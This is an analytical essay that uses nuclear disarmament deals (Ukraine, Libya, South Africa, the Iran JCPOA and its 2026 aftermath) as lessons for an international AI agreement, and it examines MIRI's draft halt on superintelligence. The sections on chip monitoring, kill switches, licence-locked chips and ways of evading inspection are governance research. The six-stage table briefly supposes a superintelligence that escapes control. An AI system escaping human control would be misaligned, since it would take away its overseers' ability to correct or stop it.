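If the warheads left at an even pace, Ukraine still had about two-thirds of them when it received the memorandum. It could make Russia deliver fuel by threatening to hold back the next trainload if a delivery was missed. But Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders had no end date, and the last train left in 1996. After that, Ukraine, like A in the model of unequal exchange, had nothing left to withhold if Russia broke its promise.

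A slower disarmament schedule would hardly have helped Ukraine. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, almost 18 years after the last train carried warheads out of Ukraine, and began its full-scale invasion in 2022. Many of the missiles and warheads were already near the end of their service life in the 1990s.

Ukraine also made little use of the consultation clause. In 2013 Russia restricted trade to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. This looks like the economic coercion that the memorandum ruled out, but Brookings notes that Ukraine did not invoke the memorandum. Ukraine registered it with the United Nations in October 2014, after losing Crimea.

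Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025) faults the other signatories for not doing enough to stop Russia. The criticism may be fair politically, but the Budapest Memorandum did not oblige Britain or the United States to defend Ukraine, and the weapons they later sent went beyond what they had promised.

### What the two countries really gave up

Libya had no nuclear weapons to keep, so its case does not support the usual lesson that Libya and Ukraine would have been safe if they had kept their weapons. Libya had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan but had received only two complete ones, and the IAEA found no evidence that it had taken steps to build a bomb. The Wisconsin Project's *Libya's Nuclear Update* (2004) judged that Libya was still years away from having one. Libya might have built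 one by 2011, but only after more years of sanctions, with its main supplier exposed and the United States threatening countries that sought such weapons.

Libya still had chemical weapons in 2011, but they did not deter NATO from intervening. It had destroyed only about 54 per cent of its declared mustard gas, and the new government later found two stockpiles that Gaddafi had never declared.

Ukraine had nuclear warheads but could not readily use them. Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, points out in NTI's *Risky Business* that the government had neither operational control of them nor the nuclear fuel industry to sustain a weapons programme. According to an official American history quoted by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, Moscow held the authority to launch them.

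However, Ukraine had some physical control over the nuclear weapons on its territory. In late 1993 American officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops guarded the stored warheads, and that Ukrainians also manned the launch posts. According to Pifer, Russian officers trusted their former comrades but had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution. American officials thought Ukraine might be technically able to gain control of the missiles. Nobody established how long that would have taken, so the breakout time that Ukraine gave up is unknown.

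Sinovets and Budjeryn argue that American leaders mistakenly assumed Ukraine wanted a deterrent, when its main claim was that it owned the weapons as one of the Soviet Union's heirs. This may partly explain why the negotiators dealt with payment so much more thoroughly than with security. Ukraine's case also shows that a state can be paid well for something it cannot yet use.

Mearsheimer (1993), in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, thought Ukraine should keep the weapons. He argued that Russia might try to reconquer Ukraine, that it could not hold off a nuclear power with conventional forces, and that no country would give it a meaningful guarantee. *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, a reply in the same journal, concedes that such arguments are not "trivial or easily dismissable".

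The main objections concern what would have happened to Ukraine in the meantime. Pifer, a former American ambassador to Kyiv, stresses that Russia would not have accepted a nuclear Ukraine and that trying to keep the weapons might have led to a crisis. The weapons would have cost more than the collapsing economy could afford, and Ukraine would have lost much of the Western aid and cooperation that followed the deal. Budjeryn's book *Inheriting the Bomb* concludes that disarmament was right for Ukraine as well as for the world, according to a 2023 review in the online publication *Current*. Ash Carter, who took part in the negotiations and later became US defence secretary, also said the Ukrainians "made the right choice" in an interview published by the Belfer Center at Harvard.

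Mearsheimer was right that the promises would not protect Ukraine, and Pifer's remark that few people saw a risk of a major war looks worse since Russia's invasion. But if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons, as Mearsheimer proposed, it would have had to survive several years in which Russia had strong reason to attack and Ukraine might have had no working deterrent. Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Russia has not invaded either, so disarmament alone cannot explain the invasion of Ukraine.

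### South Africa

South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons without being promised anything in return, so no other government could break a promise to it. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear weapons and had already dismantled them. Long and Grillot (2000) compare South Africa with Ukraine. They argue that theories based on military power would have predicted that both countries would keep a deterrent, and that their leaders' ideas and beliefs explain the decisions better.

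South Africa had dismantled its nuclear weapons in secret, so inspectors had to work backwards from records and measurements to check that no weapons-grade uranium was missing. That was good enough for a country whose rivals no longer worried about it, but Washington and Beijing would each want to watch the other's dismantling as it happened.

### What could replace a written assurance

A state that gave up its AI data centres would be closer to Libya than to Ukraine, because it would lose the means of building something whose value nobody could yet measure. A state with a rival of similar strength could insist that the rival make an equally lasting cut. A smaller state would need some other protection, because destroying its few data centres would not persuade the United States or China to destroy theirs.

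A state that gives up its AI industry could ask for a broader promise than Ukraine and Libya received. The Budapest Memorandum and Britain's letter to Libya provided for Security Council action only against nuclear, chemical or biological attack, and both countries were later attacked with conventional weapons. An assurance that covered only attacks using AI would also leave out conventional attacks. Without its own AI industry, the state would also be vulnerable to an embargo on chips or to foreign companies cutting off the AI services that its hospitals and banks use.

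The state would also need someone other than the accused to decide when help is due. For instance, the larger powers could deposit money or chips with a third country, which would hand them to the smaller state if a named panel found a breach. No signatory could veto the panel's finding.

Neither arrangement would have saved Gaddafi. Other governments intervened because of how he treated his own people, and few would sign a promise to stand aside whatever a regime does. A government that fears such intervention will want to keep some capability, and an agreement could let it store some of its chips at home under seal. Libya's last few kilograms of uranium were a poor reserve because they were dangerous to keep and of little use. Chips are safer to store but soon fall behind. If chip speed doubles every two years, a six-year-old reserve has an eighth of the computing power of the same number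 of new chips. The state would therefore need the right to replace its stored chips periodically, and its partners would have to accept that its disarmament would never be complete.

The larger powers might refuse all of this, as the United States refused Ukraine a treaty. The smaller state could still give up what it has in stages in return for compensation, as Ukraine did with its warheads, but it should ask for enough to make the deal worthwhile even if the accompanying promises prove worthless.

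## The Iran nuclear deal

Iran's concessions were easier to reverse than Libya's. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) of July 2015, Iran put most of its uranium enrichment equipment into storage on its own soil, where it could reclaim it if the deal broke down. Most of the sanctions relief granted by the other parties (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union) was also easy to withdraw. The United States withdrew its relief in 2018, and Iran began reversing its concessions a year later.

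Most of the bargaining concerned enrichment. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can make both, so a country with a civil enrichment plant has most of what it needs to make bomb fuel.

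### What each side gave up

The reversal times in the table are rough estimates, except for the UN sanctions, where the deal set a timetable.

| Step | Who took it | What reversing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Stored about 13,000 centrifuges under IAEA monitoring | Iran | Months of reinstallation, which inspectors would notice at once |
| Cut its enriched uranium from about 10,000 kilograms to 300 | Iran | Probably years for the full amount, but far less for one bomb's worth |
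| Removed the core of the Arak reactor and filled it with concrete | Iran | Probably years |
| Admitted inspectors to more sites | Iran | Days |
| Suspended sanctions on foreign companies that deal with Iran | United States | A presidential decision |
| Ended most economic and financial sanctions | European Union | A new decision by the member governments |
| Ended its earlier sanctions resolutions | UN Security Council | About two months |
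| Gave Iran access to frozen oil revenue | United States and other governments | Impossible once Iran had spent the money |

*Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017) describes the core of the Arak reactor as unusable after Iran filled it with concrete. The reactor could have made plutonium for weapons, and Iran agreed to rebuild it to a design that would produce much less. Even filling the core with concrete was less final than it looked. In 2019 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the country had secretly bought a duplicate set of the tubes it filled.

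The American concession was easier to undo than the European one. The EU terminated its main sanctions, but the United States only waived its own, and most American companies still could not trade with Iran. The negotiators scheduled an exchange of more durable legal commitments for October 2023, eight years into the deal. Washington promised to ask Congress then to permanently end the sanctions it had waived, and Iran was to ask its parliament around the same time to ratify the rules that gave inspectors wider access.

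The released money was the only part of the sanctions relief that nobody could take back. The US Treasury estimated that Iran would be able to use a little over $50 billion of its frozen reserves. Critics of the deal objected to releasing so much at the start when most of the limits on Iran's nuclear program were temporary.

### Iran moved first

The exchange began with an interim agreement in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent, began to dilute or convert what it had already enriched to that level, and halted most work at Arak. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its own frozen oil revenue in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments depended on how much uranium it had diluted. This arrangement was close to the exchange in slices. Both sides complied well enough to extend the agreement while they negotiated the full deal.

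The full deal took effect on 18 October 2015, known as Adoption Day. The United States and the EU published the legal texts to lift their sanctions, but the texts did not yet apply. Iran then started removing centrifuges, and in late December a ship took about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. On 16 January 2016, Implementation Day, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed its first set of steps, and sanctions relief began the same day.

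Iran was most exposed in the three weeks after the ship sailed with its enriched uranium. If the United States had then refused to lift the sanctions, Iran could not have got the uranium back. But it had received natural uranium in return and still had all its centrifuges, so it could have started enriching again. A refusal would also have been awkward because the other governments had already published exactly what they would do and when. In an AI agreement, the United States could similarly publish an order relaxing its chip export controls that would take effect only when inspectors confirmed that China had sealed an agreed number of chips.

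### A year to break out

The United States sought a breakout time of at least a year, counting only the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb. *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) cites the US government's estimate that the deal would lengthen this time from 2–3 months to 12 months.

A rough calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and Chin and Lincy put the effort needed to enrich uranium for one bomb at about 4,000 units. Iran's basic centrifuge, the IR-1, performs perhaps 0.8 units a year. The 19,000 centrifuges Iran had before the deal, nearly all of them IR-1s, could have done the work in a little over three months, or sooner if they started with partly enriched uranium. The 5,060 that the deal allowed Iran to use would need about a year.

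The true figure could have been higher or lower. Iran could have begun with its remaining 300 kilograms and brought machines out of storage, but centrifuges also break down. Iran would also have needed time to build a warhead.

The year was meant to give other governments time to notice a violation and respond. That was ample for diplomacy or an air strike, but short for economic pressure, since the earlier sanctions had taken several years to bring Iran to an agreement. The target was also temporary. After ten years Iran could start to install more powerful centrifuges, and after 15 it could enrich as much uranium as it liked, to any level. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, wanted an annual capacity of 190,000 separative work units within 15 years. Chin and Lincy calculate that this would be enough for about 47 bombs a year, or one roughly every eight days.

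### How snapback avoided a veto

The Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions on Iran, Russia or China could have stopped it from imposing them again. The negotiators solved this with snapback, a rule that restores lifted sanctions without the Council having to agree again.

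A party with a complaint would first take it to a joint commission of all the parties, which had 15 days to resolve it. Foreign ministers could then take another 15 days, and a three-member panel could give a non-binding opinion. If the complainant was still dissatisfied, it could notify the Security Council. The old sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto that resolution, the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back alone.

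Perkovich and colleagues thought this gave the Western powers significant leverage, but they noted that countries that had resumed trade with Iran might be reluctant to stop, and that Iran had warned it would treat any renewed sanctions as grounds to stop complying. Snapback was therefore poorly suited to small breaches. Iran twice exceeded its limit on heavy water, a material used in reactors like the one at Arak, and no government triggered snapback in response.

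Iran had no comparable protection. If the United States restored its sanctions, no rule would lift them after 30 days, and no UN vote could compel American banks to deal with Iran. Iran's only remedy was to stop meeting its own commitments, which would give the other parties a reason to trigger snapback against it. Another party could break the deal first and leave Iran to choose between complying without getting anything in return and breaking the deal too.

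### Withdrawal and response

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018. His administration had certified a year earlier that Iran was complying, and the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Foreign companies had 90 or 180 days to end their business with Iran before American sanctions applied again.

The European governments stayed in the deal but could not deliver much of what they had promised. The restored American sanctions threatened any foreign bank or company that dealt with Iran, and most chose to keep their access to the American market. The United States could therefore reverse the European concession in practice as well as its own, even though the EU formally controlled whether European relief continued.

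Iran kept complying for a year and then broke the deal's limits in stages. It announced the first step in May 2019 and further ones in July, September and November, and promised to undo them if it received the sanctions relief it was owed. In late 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian parliament ordered much larger steps. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, 21 months after it first exceeded the 3.67 per cent limit.

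The Arms Control Association's *Restoring the JCPOA's Nuclear Limits*, last reviewed in February 2022, describes the steps Iran would have needed to take to reverse each breach.

| Breach | How Iran could undo it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Too much enriched uranium (2019) | Ship it out or dilute it | Nothing |
| Enrichment above 3.67 per cent (2019) | Stop and readjust the centrifuges | Some experience |
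| Advanced centrifuges (2019) | Dismantle them and store them under seal | Knowledge of how well each model works |
| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant (2019) | Stop, and remove the uranium and some piping | Little |
| End of the wider inspections (2021) | Readmit inspectors and hand over stored recordings | Gaps, if recordings were missing |
| Uranium metal production (2021) | Remove the equipment and export the metal | Experience useful for making a bomb |

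The association judged that Iran could undo most of this within about three months if it had the political will, but that its engineers would keep what they had learned. It expected the new knowledge about centrifuges to shorten the restored breakout time only slightly. It was more worried about the experience with uranium metal, because Iran did not appear to have made much of it before.

Iran's breaches were measured and public, and they gave it something to trade. They also show a limit to proportionate retaliation. Iran's uranium stockpile could grow or shrink in response to each side's behaviour, but the knowledge it gained would remain, so every round of breaking and restoring the deal would have left it somewhat closer to a bomb. Similarly, a state that responded to a broken AI agreement by resuming large training runs would keep what it learned, even if it later deleted the models.

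### The failed revival

The Biden administration opened talks in 2021 to bring the United States and Iran back into the deal. Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which no American president can give without a treaty or a law. According to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, Iran rejected a draft agreement in 2022. By late 2024, Iran could have made enough fuel for one bomb in two weeks or less, although a finished weapon would probably have taken several months to more than a year.

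In November 2024 Iran told the IAEA it would stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and it began preparing to do so. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) observed that the wording implied an easily reversible measure that would not lengthen the breakout time, and argued that the offer deserved no reward. The IAEA's board censured Iran that month for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear material. Iran responded by activating centrifuges, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Activates Centrifuges After IAEA Rebuke*.

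The institute was right that Iran could have reversed the freeze, but a freeze can be useful for as long as it lasts, as the one on North Korea's reactor was. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent grew from about 182 kilograms in late October 2024 to about 441 kilograms in mid-June 2025. The increase would be enough for roughly six bombs if enriched further. Nobody knows whether Iran would have kept to the freeze, but the other governments would have lost little by delaying the censure to find out.

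### The strikes and the return of UN sanctions

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Iran told the agency the same day that it had another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States joined on 22 June, and the two countries' strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

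The bombing did far more lasting damage to Iran's plants than the deal had, but it also ended the monitoring that had let other governments know where the uranium was. Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites and has not said what happened to the uranium.

Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the rule was due to expire. They offered to postpone the sanctions for up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed, so no country had to use a veto. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

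The rule worked as intended, but Russia and China denied that the sanctions were valid. A vote can restore a legal obligation without making other countries enforce it. The United States had a similar problem in 2020, when it tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal and almost every other Council member refused to recognise the attempt.

Snapback also failed to restore full inspections. By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites but had no access to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). When the agency's board demanded information about the uranium that month, Iran cancelled an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran had already lost its sanctions relief and its main plants, so its partners had little left to threaten it with except another attack.

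### The 2026 war and memorandum

That attack came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and Iranian president Masoud Pezeshkian signed a 14-point memorandum on 17 June.

The memorandum put the steps in a different order from 2015. Iran was to open the strait and the United States to lift its naval blockade immediately, while the two sides had 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal (Axios' *READ* (2026) has the text as an American official read it out). Iran could sell oil in the meantime. It agreed to at least dilute its highly enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, with the details left for the final deal. In exchange, the United States would eventually end all its sanctions, but for the time being it only waived some of them (AP's *US and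 Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The Treasury's licence for oil sales ran until 21 August.

In 2015 inspections had come before relief, but now they had no date. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance expected to discuss inspections within days, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said they would have to wait for the final agreement. Members of both American parties complained that Iran was receiving relief in return for vague promises.

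All the early steps were easy to undo, and both countries soon undid them. About two weeks after the deal was announced, the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. American air strikes resumed on 7 July, and Trump reinstated the blockade six days later. Each government accused the other of breaking the memorandum first, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). Iran's spokesman said his country would follow the principle of "commitment for commitment", which the Six-Party Talks had adopted for North Korea in 2005. The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* reports that the memorandum's 60-day deadline passed without a nuclear deal.

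Quick reversal can deter cheating only if both sides agree on what counts as cheating. The two governments had barely begun to set up working groups on monitoring and disputes when the shooting resumed. They also disagreed about who would control the strait, and Israel said the memorandum did not bind it. Countries that have just been at war would struggle to keep an agreement of any design, so this failure is little evidence about whether reversible first steps could work between the United States and China.

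### The missing uranium

The IAEA's most recent figure for Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent is 441 kilograms, from June 2025, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. In September 2026 the agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) notes that Russia and China could veto any new sanctions. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that inspections were "materially impossible" during a war.

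The United States and its European allies complained in November that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about the uranium for a year and a half. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter (Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026)). The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). It has also noticed regular traffic at the entrance to nearby tunnels where Iran is thought to keep the uranium.

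A small plant could turn that uranium into bomb fuel because most of the enrichment work is already done. By the standard formula, enriching 42 kilograms from 60 per cent to about 90 per cent takes about 60 separative work units, compared with 4,000 when starting from natural uranium. If each of Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuges performs about five units a year, a single group of 166 could do it in less than a month. The strikes greatly lengthened the time Iran would need to rebuild its enrichment industry, but may therefore have added much less to its breakout time.

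Inspectors who return will have to reconstruct what happened to the material, which veterans of earlier talks expect to be long, hard work (Furlong, *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*). If the inspectors find less than 441 kilograms, they may be unable to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in a hidden store.

A new deal does not look close. Vance wrote to the head of Iran's security council to propose direct talks, but on 12 November Trump said the United States did not need an agreement and told Vance to concentrate on domestic matters (Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026)). By early December Vance was again coordinating messages through Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that no direct talks are planned, mainly because Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end the blockade before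 they meet. Still, on 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)).

In 2015 Iran dismantled equipment for three months before it received its main sanctions relief. It now wants relief before it will negotiate. This demand is partly a bargaining position, but Iran also has good reason to think that an American promise of relief may not outlast the president who makes it.

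### Why the deal failed

Opponents of the deal in Washington often blamed its sunset clauses, which set the dates when Iran's limits would end, and Trump cited them when he withdrew in May 2018. The clauses made the deal less valuable to the United States, because Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build a large enrichment industry. But when Trump withdrew, none of the main limits on enrichment had expired, and the first would not loosen until 2023. By leaving, the United States gave up at least five more years of limits. The sunset clauses help to explain why the deal had so few American defenders, but they did not require the United States to leave in 2018.

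Iranian officials complained instead that the economic benefits were slow to arrive. Oil exports recovered quickly and the economy grew by more than 10 per cent in the first year, but large international banks stayed away for fear of the remaining American sanctions. Iran's disappointment can't directly explain the collapse, since Iran stayed in the deal, but the lack of investment may have mattered. In Chisik's model of trade, partners become more reliable as they invest in each other. American companies were mostly barred from Iran, and Boeing, one of the few exceptions, had agreed to sell 80 airliners but delivered none by 2018. Hardly any American business therefore stood to lose much if the deal ended.

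The US withdrawal had more to do with how easily Washington could undo its sanctions relief. Trump needed no vote in Congress, no other country's consent and no evidence that Iran had cheated. The relief also depended on waivers that officials had to renew several times a year, so the administration had to keep deciding whether to stay in the deal. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, there would have been no waivers to renew, and restoring the sanctions would have required another law.

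However, the deal's designers used waivers because most members of Congress opposed the agreement in 2015, and a version that depended on their votes would probably never have taken effect. Politics outside the deal was the main cause of both its weak form and its end. Trump had campaigned against it and wanted an agreement that also covered Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups abroad. A more durable design might have delayed his withdrawal but is very unlikely to have changed his mind.

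The example of A and B suggested that a deal can hold when both sides can take back their concessions, because a side that did so would lose the other's. Iran could reverse its concessions easily enough to make that threat, and it eventually carried it out. The threat did not deter Washington, which seems to have thought that Iran would give in to renewed sanctions or that the limits were not worth much anyway. Iran's year of patience may have encouraged the belief that it would give in. This kind of deterrence works only if each government values what it receives, and a new government can value it very differently from the last one.

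Iran might have been safer with a snapback of its own. Russia had taken most of Iran's enriched uranium, so the parties could have agreed that Russia would return an equal amount if the United States restored sanctions without first proving a violation. That would have restored Iran's leverage within weeks, without its having to build any centrifuges, but it would have been very hard to defend in Congress.

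## The MIRI draft agreement: a halt that keeps the chips

The draft agreement from MIRI, an American AI safety group, would leave the critical equipment with its owners, as the Iran deal did, but it tries to make withdrawal much harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They fear that such a system, if built with present methods, would cause human extinction, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

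### What the draft would limit

The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that it used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using their existing models, but any further training run on those models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

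These limits are low. The largest run the draft allows is a thousandth the size of the 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier breakout examples, and about a third the size of the run that trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that maximum size would cost around a million dollars, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Nobody knows how large a run it would take to produce a dangerous system, so MIRI set the ban well below the compute used to train the best current models, and it calls even that a gamble.

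Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared site that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are.

States would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters. That deadline looks unrealistic, because an appendix to the same draft allows two years for finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably couldn't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips. The draft also restricts research on better chips and more efficient training, because a violator would otherwise need less hardware every year.

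An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections. Its head could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

A member could undo most of this quickly. By the paper's figures, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the training limit in under three hours. The research restrictions might be slower to reverse, because teams would disperse and lose practice, as American nuclear testers did.

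### Six stages

MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says the team does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. The draft describes a six-stage route, which the team calls a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The last column of the table is an assessment of how easily a state could go back.

| Stage | Main steps | How easily a state could go back |
|---|---|---|
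| 1. Foundations | Pledge not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals; track chips at home and declare some of the data | At once, though the rival keeps the data |
| 2. Communication | Open secure channels between senior officials; report each year on powerful AI systems and data centre locations; give notice of large training runs | At once, though the rival still knows where the data centres are |
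| 3. Preparation | Negotiate limits and jointly test ways to check how chips are used | At once, though inspectors keep what they have learned |
| 4. Binding agreement | Ban large training runs, put chips under monitoring, supervise chip factories and restrict research | In practice, within days; legally, only after a year's notice and the loss of the chips |
| 5. Solving the problems | Research how to control superintelligence and how to handle unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | Governments can stop the funding, but published findings remain |
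| 6. Superintelligence | Build it with safeguards in place | Perhaps never, if it escapes control |

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the second stage. Like that channel, most steps in the first three stages require too little sacrifice to reveal much about either side's intentions. The fourth stage then requires nearly everything within months. Yoder and Haynes's model suggests that an intermediate step would be more informative. For instance, the two governments could apply the training ban to a third of their large data centres while still testing the inspection methods.

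Scher and colleagues consider phasing in the monitoring of chips. In one version, states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would let inspectors begin with the sites that are easiest to find and most dangerous, but Scher and colleagues warn that it might give states more opportunities to hide chips.

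### Why the authors keep the chips

The authors grant that keeping the chips shortens the breakout time. If governments decommissioned the existing chips and their supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build what it needed for a dangerous project, and others could intervene long before it finished. The authors doubt this extra time justifies shutting off all AI chips, because they think inspectors can track the chips and check how they are used.

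People could therefore keep using today's AI services. Access to chips would also be a reason to join, because the draft allows only members to own large clusters. This access resembles the continuing benefit in the exchange between A and B. A hidden cluster also gives its owner less of an advantage as long as the declared chip stocks are large.

The draft is stricter about chip factories than about chips. Chips last only a few years, but a country could join, build a chip industry with imported machines and then leave with the industry intact. The technical body would normally approve sales of chips between members, while any sale of machines for making AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China. The Council could also cap the yearly output of AI chips to keep any member from stockpiling them for a breakout.

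If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. Even then, the owner could easily switch them back on. The agreement relies on other governments to notice a violation and stop it in time.

Inspectors would probably notice a violation at declared sites, because they would be there continuously. The draft is much weaker on undeclared sites. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Iran deal negotiators designed snapback to avoid this kind of veto.

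Each government could still use its intelligence services and take what the draft calls "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on data centres. A member could take these without a vote, although the Council would review them afterwards. The threat might restrain a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk war with a nuclear power, so a government might hesitate until it was too late to stop the violation.

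The case for keeping the chips has also weakened since the authors made it. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on whether chips were training new models. They warned that checking how existing models were being used would be considerably harder. Amodei's proposed waiting period suggests that models' work on their successors already matters. An agreement signed now would have to police the use of models as well as their training, or switch off many more chips.

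### Leaving the agreement

The agreement would have no end date. A member could withdraw under the usual "extraordinary events" clause but would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with only 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months the departing state would have to send its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to a custodian approved by the Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes many chips for phones and cars. A state that left could therefore lose much of its electronics industry along with its AI industry.

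Under the MIRI draft agreement, member states keep their chips and could restart large training runs within days. A state has to do something irreversible only if it withdraws, whereas arms control treaties usually release a withdrawing state from its obligations.

It is hard to see why a major power would comply. A government that left the agreement to build superintelligence would want to keep the chips it needed, and it would do better to give no notice. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run on all the American chips would take about two days.

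A government that left because it suspected its rival of cheating would have even more to fear from complying with the terms, because it would be disarming while its rival might not be. Yet states want a withdrawal clause for this kind of emergency. The terms might work for a country with few chips that left for a lesser reason, such as the cost of inspections.

The draft would enforce the exit terms through the same protective actions, which could continue after a state had left. MIRI argues that countries outside the coalition would struggle to build superintelligence because the coalition would control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. This argument is persuasive for most countries, but the coalition depends on the United States and China. If either one left, the coalition would lose much of its power to punish states for leaving.

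Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their exit terms go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. When a reader asked what superpower would sign such terms, a member of the MIRI team admitted having little confidence in the details and added that the plan assumes at least some world leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. Such leaders might well accept the terms, but the danger, as with Iran, is that a successor will see the matter differently.

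### Kill switches, licences and foreign sites

The authors list three ways to make withdrawal harder without relying on the departing state's cooperation. One is a mutual kill switch. American and Chinese officials would install devices in each other's large clusters so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips.

This would require hardware that a state could not disable. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate that engineers would need two to five years to develop mechanisms this secure, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They had seen no significant progress by late 2025. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one to two years, for a total of three to seven. Waiting for new chips with the mechanisms built in might instead add four years.

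Even these figures may be too optimistic for a kill switch, because they are based on an owner who tampers in secret and fears being caught. A state that has openly left the agreement has no such fear, and its engineers can work on the locks undisturbed.

A government might also be reluctant to use the switch. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues this about a scheme in which the United States and China could destroy each other's data centres. If one side defects, the other can either trigger the destruction, so that both lose their data centres, or keep its own and race. Destruction would certainly cause enormous economic harm, and the defector could copy its models elsewhere first. The same reasoning applies to a mutual kill switch if the defector can still press its own. If the first to press could disable the other side's switch, both governments would have a reason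 to press early in a crisis.

Shared licensing is less drastic because nobody would have to order an attack or destroy anything. New chips would contain locks that stop them from working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. If a state withdrew, the others would stop renewing its licences, and they could resume if it returned.

If each licence lasted 30 days, a site with 100,000 chips would need about ten licence periods to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run, so the other governments could easily stop it. But if the entire American stock had such locks, it could finish the run on its first licence. Licences would therefore have to last hours, or allow only a fixed number of operations. Older chips would have no locks and might keep working for several years.

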